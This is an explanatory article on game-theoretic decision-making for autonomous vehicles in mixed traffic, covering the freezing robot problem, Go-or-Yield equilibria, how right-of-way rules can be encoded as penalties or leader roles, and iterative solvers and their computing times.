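# Game-theoretic decision-making for autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic, and whether it keeps them within traffic rules

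## What must a car decide when paths cross, and why is that a game?

Game-theoretic decision-making is a way of planning an autonomous vehicle's movements that treats the people around the vehicle as decision makers whose choices depend on what it does. Engineers use it mostly where paths cross or join, such as intersections, roundabouts and on-ramps.

In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Engineers call the automated vehicle whose planner is under discussion the ego vehicle. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the ego vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. It has to infer them from how others move, the context and the traffic rules.

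Intersections make this decision hard because paths meet at so many points. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, count 32 points where the paths of motor vehicles meet at a standard four-leg intersection. The paths cross at 16 of these points, and 12 of those crossings involve a left turn. Cyclists and pedestrians add another 24 points of conflict with motor traffic. At each point, the ego vehicle must decide whether to pass before or after the other road user. The right choice depends on what the other is about to do, which depends in turn on what the ego vehicle seems about to do.

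### Predicting first and planning second

Conventional driving software avoids this circularity by predicting first and then planning. One module forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and a second looks for a safe path based on that forecast. Most existing systems work this way, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). This is reasonable on an open road, where the car in front will do much the same thing whatever the car behind it is planning.

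Suppose the ego vehicle is in a lane that is about to end, beside a slow, tightly packed queue. The planner forecasts that each car in the queue will keep its present speed, leaving no gap, so it waits. Each new forecast has the same result, and the ego vehicle stays where it is. One of the drivers would probably have slowed down if it had edged over, but a forecast that ignores the ego vehicle's own plan cannot include that possibility. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTERACT* that more accurate forecasting cannot solve it, because the forecast doesn't take the plan into account. Even a perfect forecast of what the queue will do while the ego vehicle waits does not cover what the queue will do if it moves.

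The Week's *Google's driverless cars follow all traffic rules perfectly* quotes a New York Times account of a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop. It kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports the first large experiment on the problem, in which a robot travelled among pedestrians in a Caltech dining hall 488 times at peak hours. Trautman found that freezing had little to do with how accurately a robot forecast each person's movements, which earlier researchers had tried to improve. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a planner that modelled this did about as well as human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre. A state-of-the-art planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three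 times as often.

For cars, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) kept the prediction network and planning algorithm the same and varied only the connection between them. When the car had to merge into an occupied adjacent lane, the predict-first version succeeded in 37.5% of runs. A version that made separate forecasts for different candidate motions, and weighed several possible reactions to each, succeeded in 75%. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the predict-first version ended in deadlock (every vehicle waits for another and none proceeds) in 15% of runs, compared with 5% for the other version. With twenty runs per scenario, the deadlock figures amount to three runs against one. The merge percentages do not fit twenty runs, though they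 would fit sixteen. The direction of the differences agrees with Trautman's result, but the samples are small and the exact sizes deserve little weight.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested three planners whose forecasts depended on the car's own plan but which handled uncertainty more crudely. In the on-ramp merge, these collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for the predict-first planner, because their forecasts overestimated how readily other drivers would yield. In effect, they treated the ego vehicle as the leader in a leader-follower game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Expecting other drivers to yield too readily is therefore a worse error than waiting.

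How much the link matters also depends on the situation. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced forecasts that depended on the car's plan with ones that didn't, the planner's score on thirty lane-change scenarios fell by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, the score rose by 0.14, which is practically no difference. Crossing somebody's path usually involves negotiation, while much other driving doesn't, even when it is difficult.

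### Right of way and order of passage

When drivers negotiate who goes first, they start from rules set by legislatures. The main rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *California Driver's Handbook* are roughly as follows.

| Situation | What a driver must do |
|---|---|
| Red light | Stop. After stopping and yielding to pedestrians, a driver may turn right unless a sign forbids it; a red arrow rules out the turn. |
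| Green light | Go, but stop for anyone still in the intersection, and do not enter without room to get all the way across before the light turns red. |
| Traffic light out of order | Treat the intersection as one with stop signs in all directions. |
| Stop sign | Make a full stop before the crosswalk or limit line, then check traffic in all directions. |
| Yield sign | Slow down, ready to stop for any vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. |
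| No lights or signs | Whoever arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, give way to the one on the right. |
| Stop signs on all four corners | Stop, then proceed as at an intersection without signs. |
| T intersection without signs | Give way to traffic on the through road. |
| Left turn | Give way to pedestrians and to any approaching vehicle close enough to be dangerous. |
| Pedestrians | Give way at crosswalks, marked or unmarked, and slow down or stop for people crossing elsewhere. |

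At an uncontrolled intersection, which has no traffic lights, stop signs or yield signs, the car on the right usually has priority. This rule comes from section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The section does not apply where there is a traffic signal or a yield sign, where only some of the approaches have stop signs, or where two vehicles meet head-on and one of them is turning left. A planner therefore has to work out which rule governs an encounter before it can apply any of them. Priority to the right also doesn't settle every encounter it covers. If four cars reach the four arms of an intersection at the same moment, each has to yield to the car on its right, so the rule doesn't determine which goes first.

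Right of way is the legal requirement about who must let whom go first, while the order of passage is who actually goes first, lawfully or not. The California DMV distinguishes the two when it advises drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way, and to give up their own when that will help prevent a collision. A driver who has the right of way can therefore lawfully go second. A driver without it who pushes in, and gets through because the other driver brakes, has broken the rule even though the cars didn't touch, and a safety record that counts only crashes would not include this violation.

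Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has had to deal with both overly passive cars and reports of rule-breaking. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article, Bindley (2025) recalled that the company's cars in San Francisco used to be so polite that they would wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that cars which are too passive become disruptive, and that the company had been making its own "confidently assertive". Bindley also reported that one Waymo at a multilane four-way stop accelerated together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and that police in San Bruno pulled over another for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents, but said that Waymo designs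 its driving system to respect the rules of the road. These few anecdotes can't establish how often Waymo's cars break the rules, but the four-way stop illustrates how a car can go earlier than its turn without gaining the right of way.

### Two cars, two choices

Qin and colleagues list three ingredients of a mathematical game: players, strategies and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome suits a player. Planning software more often uses the negative of the payoff, a cost function, which the modelled road user tries to minimise. This function might be a weighted sum of delay, effort and collision risk.

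Suppose cars A and B approach an uncontrolled intersection on crossing paths. Each chooses Go or Yield without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| **A yields** | −2, 0 | −4, −4 |

The figures are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size. A collision is by far the worst outcome. A car that waits while the other passes loses a little. If both wait, they lose more, because they have lost time and still have to settle who goes. The economist Robert Sugden ranks the outcomes in the same order for drivers who meet at a crossroads and either slow down or maintain speed (Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*).

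The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per road user, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In symbols, as in Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, the plans s\* form an equilibrium if for every player i

u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>\*, s<sub>−i</sub>\*) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>\*) for every alternative s<sub>i</sub>,

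where u<sub>i</sub> is player i's payoff and s<sub>−i</sub>\* stands for the plans of everybody else.

If both cars go, either would have done better by yielding (−2 rather than −100), and if both yield, either would have done better by going (0 rather than −4). If A goes and B yields, neither gains by changing its choice, because A would lose 4 by yielding and B would lose a further 98 by going. This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is the one in which B goes and A yields. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one equilibrium to the other.

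In a third equilibrium, the cars choose at random. Suppose B goes with probability p. A gets −100p on average by going and −2p − 4(1 − p), or −4 + 2p, by yielding. The two are equal when 102p = 4, so p = 4/102, or just under 4%. If each car goes with that probability, neither can do better by changing. Both cars then yield in 92% of encounters and crash in about one in 650. The average payoff is −3.92, worse than the −2 a car gets by always being the one who waits. A larger crash penalty does not help traffic much. At −10,000 instead of −100, the probability of going falls to 4/10,002, and both cars yield in more than 99.9% of encounters.

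The same threshold explains the car that never finds a gap. A predict-first planner treats the chance that the other car will go as fixed, and moves only if that chance is below 4/102. The predicted chance that the other driver will yield must therefore be above 96%, or above 99.96% if the crash penalty is 10,000. Forecasts of human drivers in dense traffic will rarely reach that level. Yet a driver who would rather lose 2 than 100 would have yielded if the ego vehicle had visibly started across.

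Computing an equilibrium is not enough either, because the other players may not play their part in it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why any player should assume that they will, and found the question especially perplexing when there are several equilibria. Suppose the planner in car A chooses the equilibrium in which A goes and B waits, while the human driving car B has in mind the one in which B goes and A waits. Each follows their own equilibrium, so both go and they collide. If each instead expects the other to go, both wait. Where there are no signals, drivers sort this out partly by creeping forward and hesitating, cues that Lin and Tian list among the things an automated vehicle must learn to read.

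### What a traffic rule adds

A traffic light solves the problem of several equilibria by picking one. Roth's lecture notes *Correlated Equilibria* (2017) illustrate this with a very similar game of Stop and Go, in which the light is green for A half the time and for B the other half. A driver with a green light knows the other has red and will yield, so going is better than yielding (0 against −4). A driver with a red light knows the other will go, so yielding is better (−2 against −100). Obeying the light is therefore each driver's best reply even if no police officer is watching, and each gets −1 on average instead of −3.92.

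The traffic light is an example of Aumann's correlated equilibrium. A chance device draws a combination of actions and suggests to each player their own part in it, and no player can gain by departing from the suggestion while the others follow theirs. Aumann notes that any random mixture of Nash equilibria qualifies, and the traffic light mixes the two in which one car goes. Other devices can do better than such a mixture in some games. In Aumann's version of the game "chicken", mutual caution gives each player 6, a player who dares alone gets 7 and leaves the other 2, and two who dare get nothing. A device that sometimes privately suggests caution to both players gives them 5 each on average, while a coin toss between the two equilibria in which one player dares gives them 4.5. Suggesting caution to both cars would not help them, because neither would go, so the best a device can do is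 send exactly one car every time.

Priority to the right coordinates drivers as a traffic light does, but without a signal. Both drivers can see which car is on the right, and this selects one equilibrium as long as they judge it the same way. But drivers may disagree about who has priority. At a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first, two drivers who arrive half a second apart can each honestly believe they were first.

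Picking an equilibrium also doesn't change the payoffs. Suppose A has the right of way. The outcome in which B goes and A yields is unlawful, but it is still an equilibrium, and if A is convinced that B will go regardless, A does best to yield. One car loses 2, the other loses nothing, and there is no collision, just as in the lawful outcome with the cars swapped. A planner that adds up only delay and collision risk therefore has no basis for preferring the lawful outcome. This is the simplest case of a planner avoiding collisions without obeying the law.

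We can give it such a basis by subtracting a penalty F from B's payoff whenever B, the car without right of way, goes.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 − F | 0, −2 |
| **A yields** | −2, −F | −4, −4 |

If A goes, B prefers to yield with or without a penalty. If A yields, B gets −F by going and −4 by yielding. Once F is above 4, B therefore does better by yielding whatever A does. A's best reply is to go, so the random equilibrium disappears and only the lawful one remains.

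A penalty F below 4 on B, the car without the right of way, leaves all three equilibria in place. In the random one, B still goes with probability 4/102, because that keeps A indifferent between going and not going, but A's probability of going falls to (4 − F)/102. With F at 3, A goes only one time in 102, even though it has the right of way.

The threshold depends on the cost of mutual yielding, not on the cost of a crash. If a planner's cost function keeps adding up delay, a long wait could raise the cost of mutual yielding from 4 to 10. A penalty of 5, which was ample on arrival, would then be too small, and going out of turn would become B's best reply to a hesitant A.

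Setting F very high avoids this but also deters B from going when it lawfully may. A might yield on purpose to wave B through, as the California DMV allows and sometimes advises. The penalty still applies to B, so both cars wait, and each gets −4. The table puts B accepting A's offer in the same cell as B barging in and forcing A to brake, because in both cases A yields and B goes. Going is lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second, so a planner needs to know why A yielded in order to penalise only the second.

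Finally, an engineer can write F into the ego vehicle's own cost function, which restrains the ego vehicle when it is car B. When the ego vehicle is car A, the penalty falls on the human driver of car B, and including it in the model of that driver is only a guess about how people give way. With F above 4 in the model, the computed answer for A is always Go. If the driver of car B has not noticed the ego vehicle, or does not care, and also goes, both get −100.

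## How does a planner compute what everyone will do?

A choice between Go and Yield is too coarse for controlling a car. A driver nearing an intersection can ease off slightly, speed up a little or shift towards the kerb, and other drivers can respond in the same way. Game-theoretic planners therefore let each road user choose from a continuous range of movements. In the simplest game of this kind, each player chooses one number, the time at which their car reaches the point where the paths cross.

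### Two arrival times

Suppose car 1 would prefer to reach the crossing point in 4 seconds and car 2 in 5 seconds. Their planned arrival times are t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>. Each car's cost is the squared deviation from its preferred time, minus 0.25 times the squared gap between the arrivals:

J<sub>1</sub> = (t<sub>1</sub> − 4)² − 0.25(t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>2</sub>)²

J<sub>2</sub> = (t<sub>2</sub> − 5)² − 0.25(t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)²

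For any given t<sub>2</sub>, car 1's cost is lowest where its derivative, 2(t<sub>1</sub> − 4) − 0.5(t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>2</sub>), is zero, which gives t<sub>1</sub> = (16 − t<sub>2</sub>)/3. The same step for car 2 gives t<sub>2</sub> = (20 − t<sub>1</sub>)/3. The planner then starts from the cars' preferred times and applies the two formulas in turn, beginning with car 1's.

| Round | t<sub>1</sub> (s) | t<sub>2</sub> (s) |
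|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.667 | 5.444 |
| 2 | 3.519 | 5.494 |
| 3 | 3.502 | 5.499 |
| Limit | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Each reply cuts the remaining error to a third. At 3.5 and 5.5 seconds, neither car gains by changing only its own time, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call the procedure iterated best response.

Car 1 goes first. Putting a yield sign in front of car 1 would not change the calculation, because no term in either car's cost function depends on the sign. Car 2 would then have the right of way, but it would still arrive half a second after its target time, behind car 1. The cars stay two seconds apart, so they don't collide, but their order depends only on which car had the earlier target time.

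The replies do not always converge. With a weight of 0.6 on the gap instead of 0.25, car 1's best reply to a time of 5 seconds for car 2 is 2.5 seconds. Car 2's best reply to that is 8.75, and car 1's next reply is −3.1, about three seconds before the planning began. An equilibrium still exists, at 7 seconds for car 1 and 2 seconds for car 2, but each reply is 1.5 times as far from it as the one before.

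### From one number to a trajectory

A planner has to compute a car's whole trajectory, not just its arrival time. A game in which players make continuous choices over time, such as how to steer and accelerate, is called a differential game. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for solving such games that several later planners adapt. One of its test cases is an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian.

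The state of this game is a list of 14 numbers. Each car contributes five (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and front-wheel angle) and the pedestrian four. The controls are what the players choose at each moment. For a car, these are its acceleration and how fast it turns its front wheels. The horizon, the stretch of future that the game covers, is 5 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each player i tries to minimise a total cost

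J<sub>i</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> g<sub>i</sub>(t, x(t), u<sub>1</sub>(t), …, u<sub>N</sub>(t)) dt,

where T is the horizon, x the state, u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>N</sub> the players' controls, and g<sub>i</sub> the cost that player i runs up at each moment. This running cost is a weighted sum of terms like these:

| Aim | Term |
|---|---|
| Progress | Squared distance from the goal, counted only near the end of the horizon |
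| Speed | Squared difference from a reference speed, with an extra penalty outside set limits |
| Comfort | Squared controls, so that hard steering and braking cost most |
| Lane | Squared distance from the lane centre, with an extra penalty beyond the lane's edge |
| Proximity | (d − distance)² when another player is closer than d, otherwise zero |

Only the proximity term involves anyone else. Without it, each player could plan alone.

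Nothing in the list distinguishes a driver who has the right of way from one who doesn't, or a crosswalk from any other stretch of road. In the computed solution, one car passes in front of the other, then slows and swerves to give the pedestrian time and room. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe the players as sharing responsibility for avoiding collisions, but on a California crosswalk the drivers would have the duty to give way. The method has no built-in term for right of way, though an engineer can add one, as researchers at the University of Waterloo did with this solver.

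More recent models have more detailed cost functions but the same omission. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a game to the recorded movements of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver has ten individual parameters, including a desired speed and a delay of up to 3 seconds in perceiving others. To anticipate conflicts, the model projects both cars' current motion 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead and penalises a driver if the predicted positions are within a few metres of each other. It has no priority rules, so the cost functions determine which car goes first. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves and do not claim that drivers solve games in their heads.

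### Solving the game by repeated approximation

Differential games rarely have a formula for their solution, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. Even ten values for each of the 14 numbers in the state would give 10<sup>14</sup> combinations. But linear-quadratic games, in which the state changes linearly with the controls and every cost is quadratic, are easy to solve. The arrival-time game was also easy because its costs are quadratic. Their derivatives are linear, so two linear equations give the answer directly. The iterative linear-quadratic method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues replaces the real game with a series of linear-quadratic games.

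1. **Guess.** Give every player a starting rule for its controls, for instance no steering and no acceleration.
2. **Simulate.** Run everyone forward under these rules, using the full equations of motion, to get a trajectory for each player.
3. **Linearise the motion.** At each time step, work out how a small change in the state or the controls would change what follows.
4. **Approximate the costs.** Replace each player's cost near the trajectory with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature.
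5. **Solve backward.** Begin at the last time step, find the controls from which no player would want to depart, and work back to the present.
6. **Update.** Move every player's rule a small way towards the new solution.
7. **Repeat** from step 2 until the trajectories stop changing.

The solver works backward from the end of the horizon. At the last time step, a player's control affects only the costs that remain, and setting the derivative of each player's cost with respect to its own control to zero gives a set of linear equations. The solver must solve them together because the players' costs depend on each other's positions. The solution gives each player a control rule that is linear in the state and a quadratic formula for the cost that player will face from then on. The solver adds this formula to the cost of the previous time step and repeats the calculation. Mathematicians call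 the linked equations coupled Riccati equations.

After each round, player i's rule has the form

u<sub>i</sub>(t) = û<sub>i</sub>(t) − P<sub>i</sub>(t)δx(t) − ηα<sub>i</sub>(t).

Here û<sub>i</sub> is the control from the last simulation, δx is the state's deviation from that simulation, and P<sub>i</sub> sets how strongly the player reacts to the deviation. The term α<sub>i</sub> is the correction computed from the easy game, and η is the fraction of it that the solver applies. Applying the full correction often made the method diverge, because the new trajectory ended up where the approximations no longer held. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed fraction such as 0.01 usually worked. Software that optimises for a single driver can shorten any step that fails to lower the cost, but this check doesn't carry over to a game, because a step that lowers one player's cost may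 raise another's.

If the corrections shrink to zero, the method has converged, but the result may not be an equilibrium of the real game. The final rules are an equilibrium of the last approximation, which leaves out some of the ways one player's controls affect another's cost. Khakpour and colleagues, who adapted the method, therefore verified separately that their solutions were approximate equilibria.

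Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested how much the initial guess in step 1 affects the result. Three simulated people had to swap places in a narrow hallway while keeping a metre apart, and the solver started from 500 random guesses. Six runs failed to converge, and the team replaced them. All but five of the runs that converged fell into three groups, each a plausible way for the three people to get past one another. In those five, people came within half a metre of each other. The method therefore usually finds a sensible answer, but which one it finds depends on the initial guess.

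### Replanning, and what the players can see

The ego vehicle carries out only the first fraction of a second of its five-second plan, observes where everyone has actually gone, and solves the game again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. The planner starts each new solution from the previous one, which is called a warm start and saves a lot of time because little has changed.

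Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it. The robot replanned every 0.25 seconds, and each solution took less than 0.05 seconds. When one person turned sharply right, contrary to the game's solution, the robot kept further to the right and then turned left to stay clear. Replanning accounts for what people have already done, but if the planner's model of them is wrong, each new forecast will be wrong too.

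Solvers also differ in what they let the players observe. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) distinguishes open-loop games, where players see only the initial state and commit to a full sequence of controls, from feedback games, where players see the current state at every step. An open-loop equilibrium does not adjust when the state changes (*First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, 2020). A feedback equilibrium gives rules for responding to any state that arises, and the iterative linear-quadratic method looks for such rules.

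The choice between an open-loop and a feedback game can affect how pushy a car is. In an open-loop game, each car chooses the best reply to the others' plans, which it treats as fixed, so it cannot gain by edging forward to make another driver brake. In a feedback game, the other driver's rule may well be to brake when a car edges forward, and the car can exploit that. Replanning lets an open-loop planner react to events, but each new plan still takes the others' plans as given. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), the two kinds of equilibrium often lead to very different trajectories when the players' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed. An engineer could therefore change who goes first by switching solvers, even with the same cost functions.

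### Other ways to find an equilibrium

Iterated best response works for trajectories as it does for arrival times, with each player in turn optimising its own trajectory while the others' stay fixed. The method is easy to understand and lets engineers reuse software written for a single car, but each update requires solving a full optimisation problem, and the trajectories may never settle. In a test by Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), it took 4 to 10 times as long as their own solver, ALGAMES, to reach a typical level of accuracy.

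A planner may not need that accuracy. *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines best responses with estimates of how likely other road users are to follow each forecast, and reports very competitive driving scores after a single round. In the arrival-time game, one round brings both cars within 0.17 seconds of equilibrium.

A potential game needs no alternating replies, because a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes plan. Minimising the potential therefore gives an equilibrium. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, give a sufficient condition for this. Each player's cost must be the sum of a part that depends only on its own plan and a part for each pair of players that is the same for both. The arrival-time game qualifies, with potential

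Φ = (t<sub>1</sub> − 4)² + (t<sub>2</sub> − 5)² − 0.25(t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>2</sub>)²,

which is lowest at 3.5 and 5.5 seconds. The potential counts the gap once, whereas the cars' total cost counts it twice. The total here has no minimum at all, since it keeps falling as the cars move further apart. Minimising a potential is therefore not the same as doing what is best for everyone together.

The symmetry condition fits poorly with traffic law, because a duty to yield makes one driver more responsible than the other for the gap between them. A planner that expressed this duty by penalizing the two drivers differently for the same gap would no longer meet Liu and Liu's condition. Weighted potential games offer a way around this. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* that other researchers have used them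 to relax the symmetry requirement.

Every cost function so far weighs a collision against delay and comfort. Le Cleac'h and colleagues instead make avoiding collisions a constraint. Their solver, ALGAMES, represents each car as a circle and requires that no two circles overlap. It combines the equations of motion with the conditions under which no player could improve its own plan by a small change, and solves them together with Newton's method, which repeatedly approximates curved functions with straight lines. It then raises the penalties on any constraint that the plans still violate, and solves again. A newer family of solvers ranks all of a driver's aims instead of adding them up.

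Soft penalties can fail to prevent collisions when space is short. Khakpour and colleagues' fitted model produced collisions in 43% of simulated conflicts that were tighter than any in their recordings. They eliminated these collisions with a much stiffer penalty on contact and new weights for steering and for avoiding conflicts, but the stiffer penalty made the solver need more iterations.

ALGAMES also largely avoided the freezing problem. In tests with 100 random starting positions for a car joining a crowded highway, it merged into the traffic in 96% of runs, while a planner that assumed everyone else would hold their speed had to wait for the whole queue to pass in 85%. In a separate test with 1,000 random variations of a merge, ALGAMES found a solution 99.5% of the time. The failures typically came from a bad first guess, in which one car drove straight through the car in front and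 the solver could not separate them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest running several guesses in parallel.

### When players expect different equilibria

A constraint can bring back the multiple equilibria of the Go and Yield game. Suppose the two cars no longer gain from a wider gap but must arrive at least 2 seconds apart. Each car now minimizes only its squared deviation from its preferred time. In equilibrium, either car can go first, arriving anywhere between 3 and 4 seconds, and the other arrives exactly 2 seconds later. For each order, the equilibria differ in how they divide the inconvenience between the cars.

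Le Cleac'h and colleagues found the same pattern in merging. A merging car can go in front of or behind another, and within either order the cars can shift to favour one or the other. For each order, their solver picks one solution by giving the shared constraint the same weight for both players, which they interpret as a form of fairness. In the arrival-time game, this means car 1 arrives at 3.5 seconds and car 2 at 5.5 if car 1 leads, and the times are swapped if car 2 leads.

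If car 1 faces the yield sign, the lawful order is for car 2 to go first. This order is still an equilibrium, although each car's cost is 2.25 instead of 0.25. A solver that starts from the preferred times, where car 1 is already ahead, will most likely end with car 1 going first. If it starts from a guess in which car 2 is ahead, it will probably keep that order. An engineer could choose the starting guess to favour the lawful order, but the other driver may expect a different one.

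The number of ways players can pass one another grows quickly with the number of players. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, found two kinds of equilibrium when two players crossed paths, and eight with three players. With three, either everyone circles the middle, clockwise or anticlockwise, or they pass through one after another in any of six orders. If each of the three pairs can pass in two ways, there are eight combinations, which matches this result. By the same count, four players would have 64 combinations and six would have 32,768, although many may not be equilibria in a given situation.

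To test how serious a mismatch is, Le Cleac'h and colleagues had two simulated cars plan a merge independently and deliberately gave them very different first guesses. In a third of 100 runs, the cars began with incompatible plans, in some cases each planning to let the other go first. As they moved and replanned, this fell to 2 in 100, partly because some merging orders became physically impossible. In the runs that stayed mismatched, each car generally stuck to its own plan. These results are encouraging, but both cars were running the same solver, and a person and a planner have less in common.

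Peters and colleagues have the robot work out which equilibrium the people around it are following. It solves the game from many initial guesses, 50 in the three-player case, and predicts what everyone would do next under each solution. It then gives more weight to the solutions whose predictions match what people do, and plays its part in the most likely one. In 100 simulated encounters, this lowered the costs of all three players compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. The simulated people always agreed among themselves on an equilibrium, which is a strong assumption at a busy intersection. The robot also adopts the order that people seem to expect, whether or not it is lawful. This is safe when it lets through a driver who should yield but clearly won't, but the same method would have the robot push in ahead of its turn if people expected it to.

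### Unknown costs and intentions

To solve the game, the ego vehicle needs everyone's cost function, but it has only its own. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that it also has a fairly good estimate of the others, which it could in principle infer from how they drive. Khakpour and colleagues, however, could not precisely estimate from their recordings the weight that drivers put on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, which is one of the most important weights for a planner that has to predict who will give way. The weight was probably hard to estimate because ordinary driving contains few close conflicts, so drivers behave much the same whether they care a lot or a little about avoiding them.

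The planner also has to assume that other road users are trying to avoid a collision. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may make their plans less cautious than those of a planner that doesn't use a game.

Huang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by assigning probabilities to different types of driver, such as fast or slow. The planner treats each type as a separate player with its own trajectory, and finds the ego vehicle's plan with the lowest expected cost over all of them. Economists call this a Bayesian game. It is also a potential game if the cost for each pair of players is symmetric and everyone has the same beliefs about the drivers' types. Sharing beliefs is a demanding condition, because the driver of an approaching car knows whether they mean to hurry and may have no idea what probabilities the ego vehicle has assigned.

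In one simulated intersection, the ego vehicle assigned probabilities of 51% and 49% to two possible intentions for each of two other cars. A version that acted on the likelier intention tried to pass in front of both cars and collided, while a version that weighed both possibilities crossed safely. Over 500 simulated crossings, the average closest distance to another car was 2.39 metres for the first version and 2.83 metres for the second. When both versions also updated their beliefs by watching the other cars move, the difference shrank, with averages of 2.87 and 2.95 metres. The other cars in these simulations knew everybody's intentions and played their equilibrium strategies exactly, which real drivers would not.

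### Computing time

A planner has to finish before its answer is out of date. *Driving is a Game* gives the usual standard as ten plans a second, or 100 milliseconds per plan, which its own implementation does not yet meet. The figures below come from different computers and different problems, so they are more useful for seeing how computing time grows within each row than for comparing the speed of different solvers.

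| Source | Road users | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, intersection from a cold start | 3 | under 250 ms |
| Le Cleac'h and colleagues, intersection | 2, 3, 4 | 50, 116, 509 ms |
| Peters and colleagues, one equilibrium from a cold start | 3, 5 | 50, 285 ms |

According to *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), the computation required by the iterative linear-quadratic method grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the size of the state, but only linearly with the length of the horizon. Looking further ahead therefore takes little computation compared with adding another car, particularly because each car also enlarges the state.

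Checking different orders of passage adds computing time. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) describes a method that first lists the ways the players could get past one another, then solves games for the promising ones. The average time per plan rose from 22 milliseconds with three players to 168 with five and 1,144 with six. With six players, most of the time was spent listing and filtering the possibilities rather than solving the games. Peters and colleagues had the same difficulty. With five players, updating all 150 candidate solutions took 19.7 seconds, although the average fell to 3.2 seconds as the robot ruled some out.

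With warm starts, Peters and colleagues could update a three-player solution in just under 2 milliseconds, compared with 50 from scratch, and ALGAMES replanned an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian 66 times a second on average. Faster algorithms also help. *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games* (Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico, 2026) reports large speed gains over simpler algorithms in simulated intersection crossings, for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

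Huang and colleagues split their potential game into pieces that many processors can solve at once. At a three-car intersection, their solver took 0.055 seconds with five driver types and 0.182 seconds with 25. A general-purpose iterative linear-quadratic solver needed more than four minutes for five types and did not finish within ten minutes for nine types. On small robots moving at about 15 centimetres a second, Huang and colleagues' solver took roughly 0.05 seconds per plan.

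Another approach is to stop the solver early. Liu and Liu's planner handles five cars at an intersection, replans every 0.24 seconds, and runs only two or three Newton iterations each time, starting from a warm start that should already be close to the solution. Its plans were close to the exact solution while the cars were far apart, because the game changed little from one moment to the next. The errors grew when the cars reached the middle of the intersection and the game began to change quickly. More iterations reduced the average error but took longer, so a planner with a fixed time limit is likely to be least accurate when the cars are closest together.

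## What happens when right of way decides who leads and who follows?

Both players have the same role in a Nash equilibrium, so right of way can affect it only through the cost functions. In a leader-follower game, one player commits first, so an engineer can make the car with the right of way the leader without changing either cost function.

### The leader's advantage

In the game of Go and Yield, each car loses 100 if they collide and 4 if both yield. If only one yields, it loses 2 and the other loses nothing. Suppose A leads. If A goes, B's best reply is to yield, so A gets 0. If A yields, B's best reply is to go, so A gets −2. A therefore goes and B yields. The game has three equilibria when the cars choose simultaneously, but only this one outcome when A leads. If A has the right of way, the outcome is also lawful.

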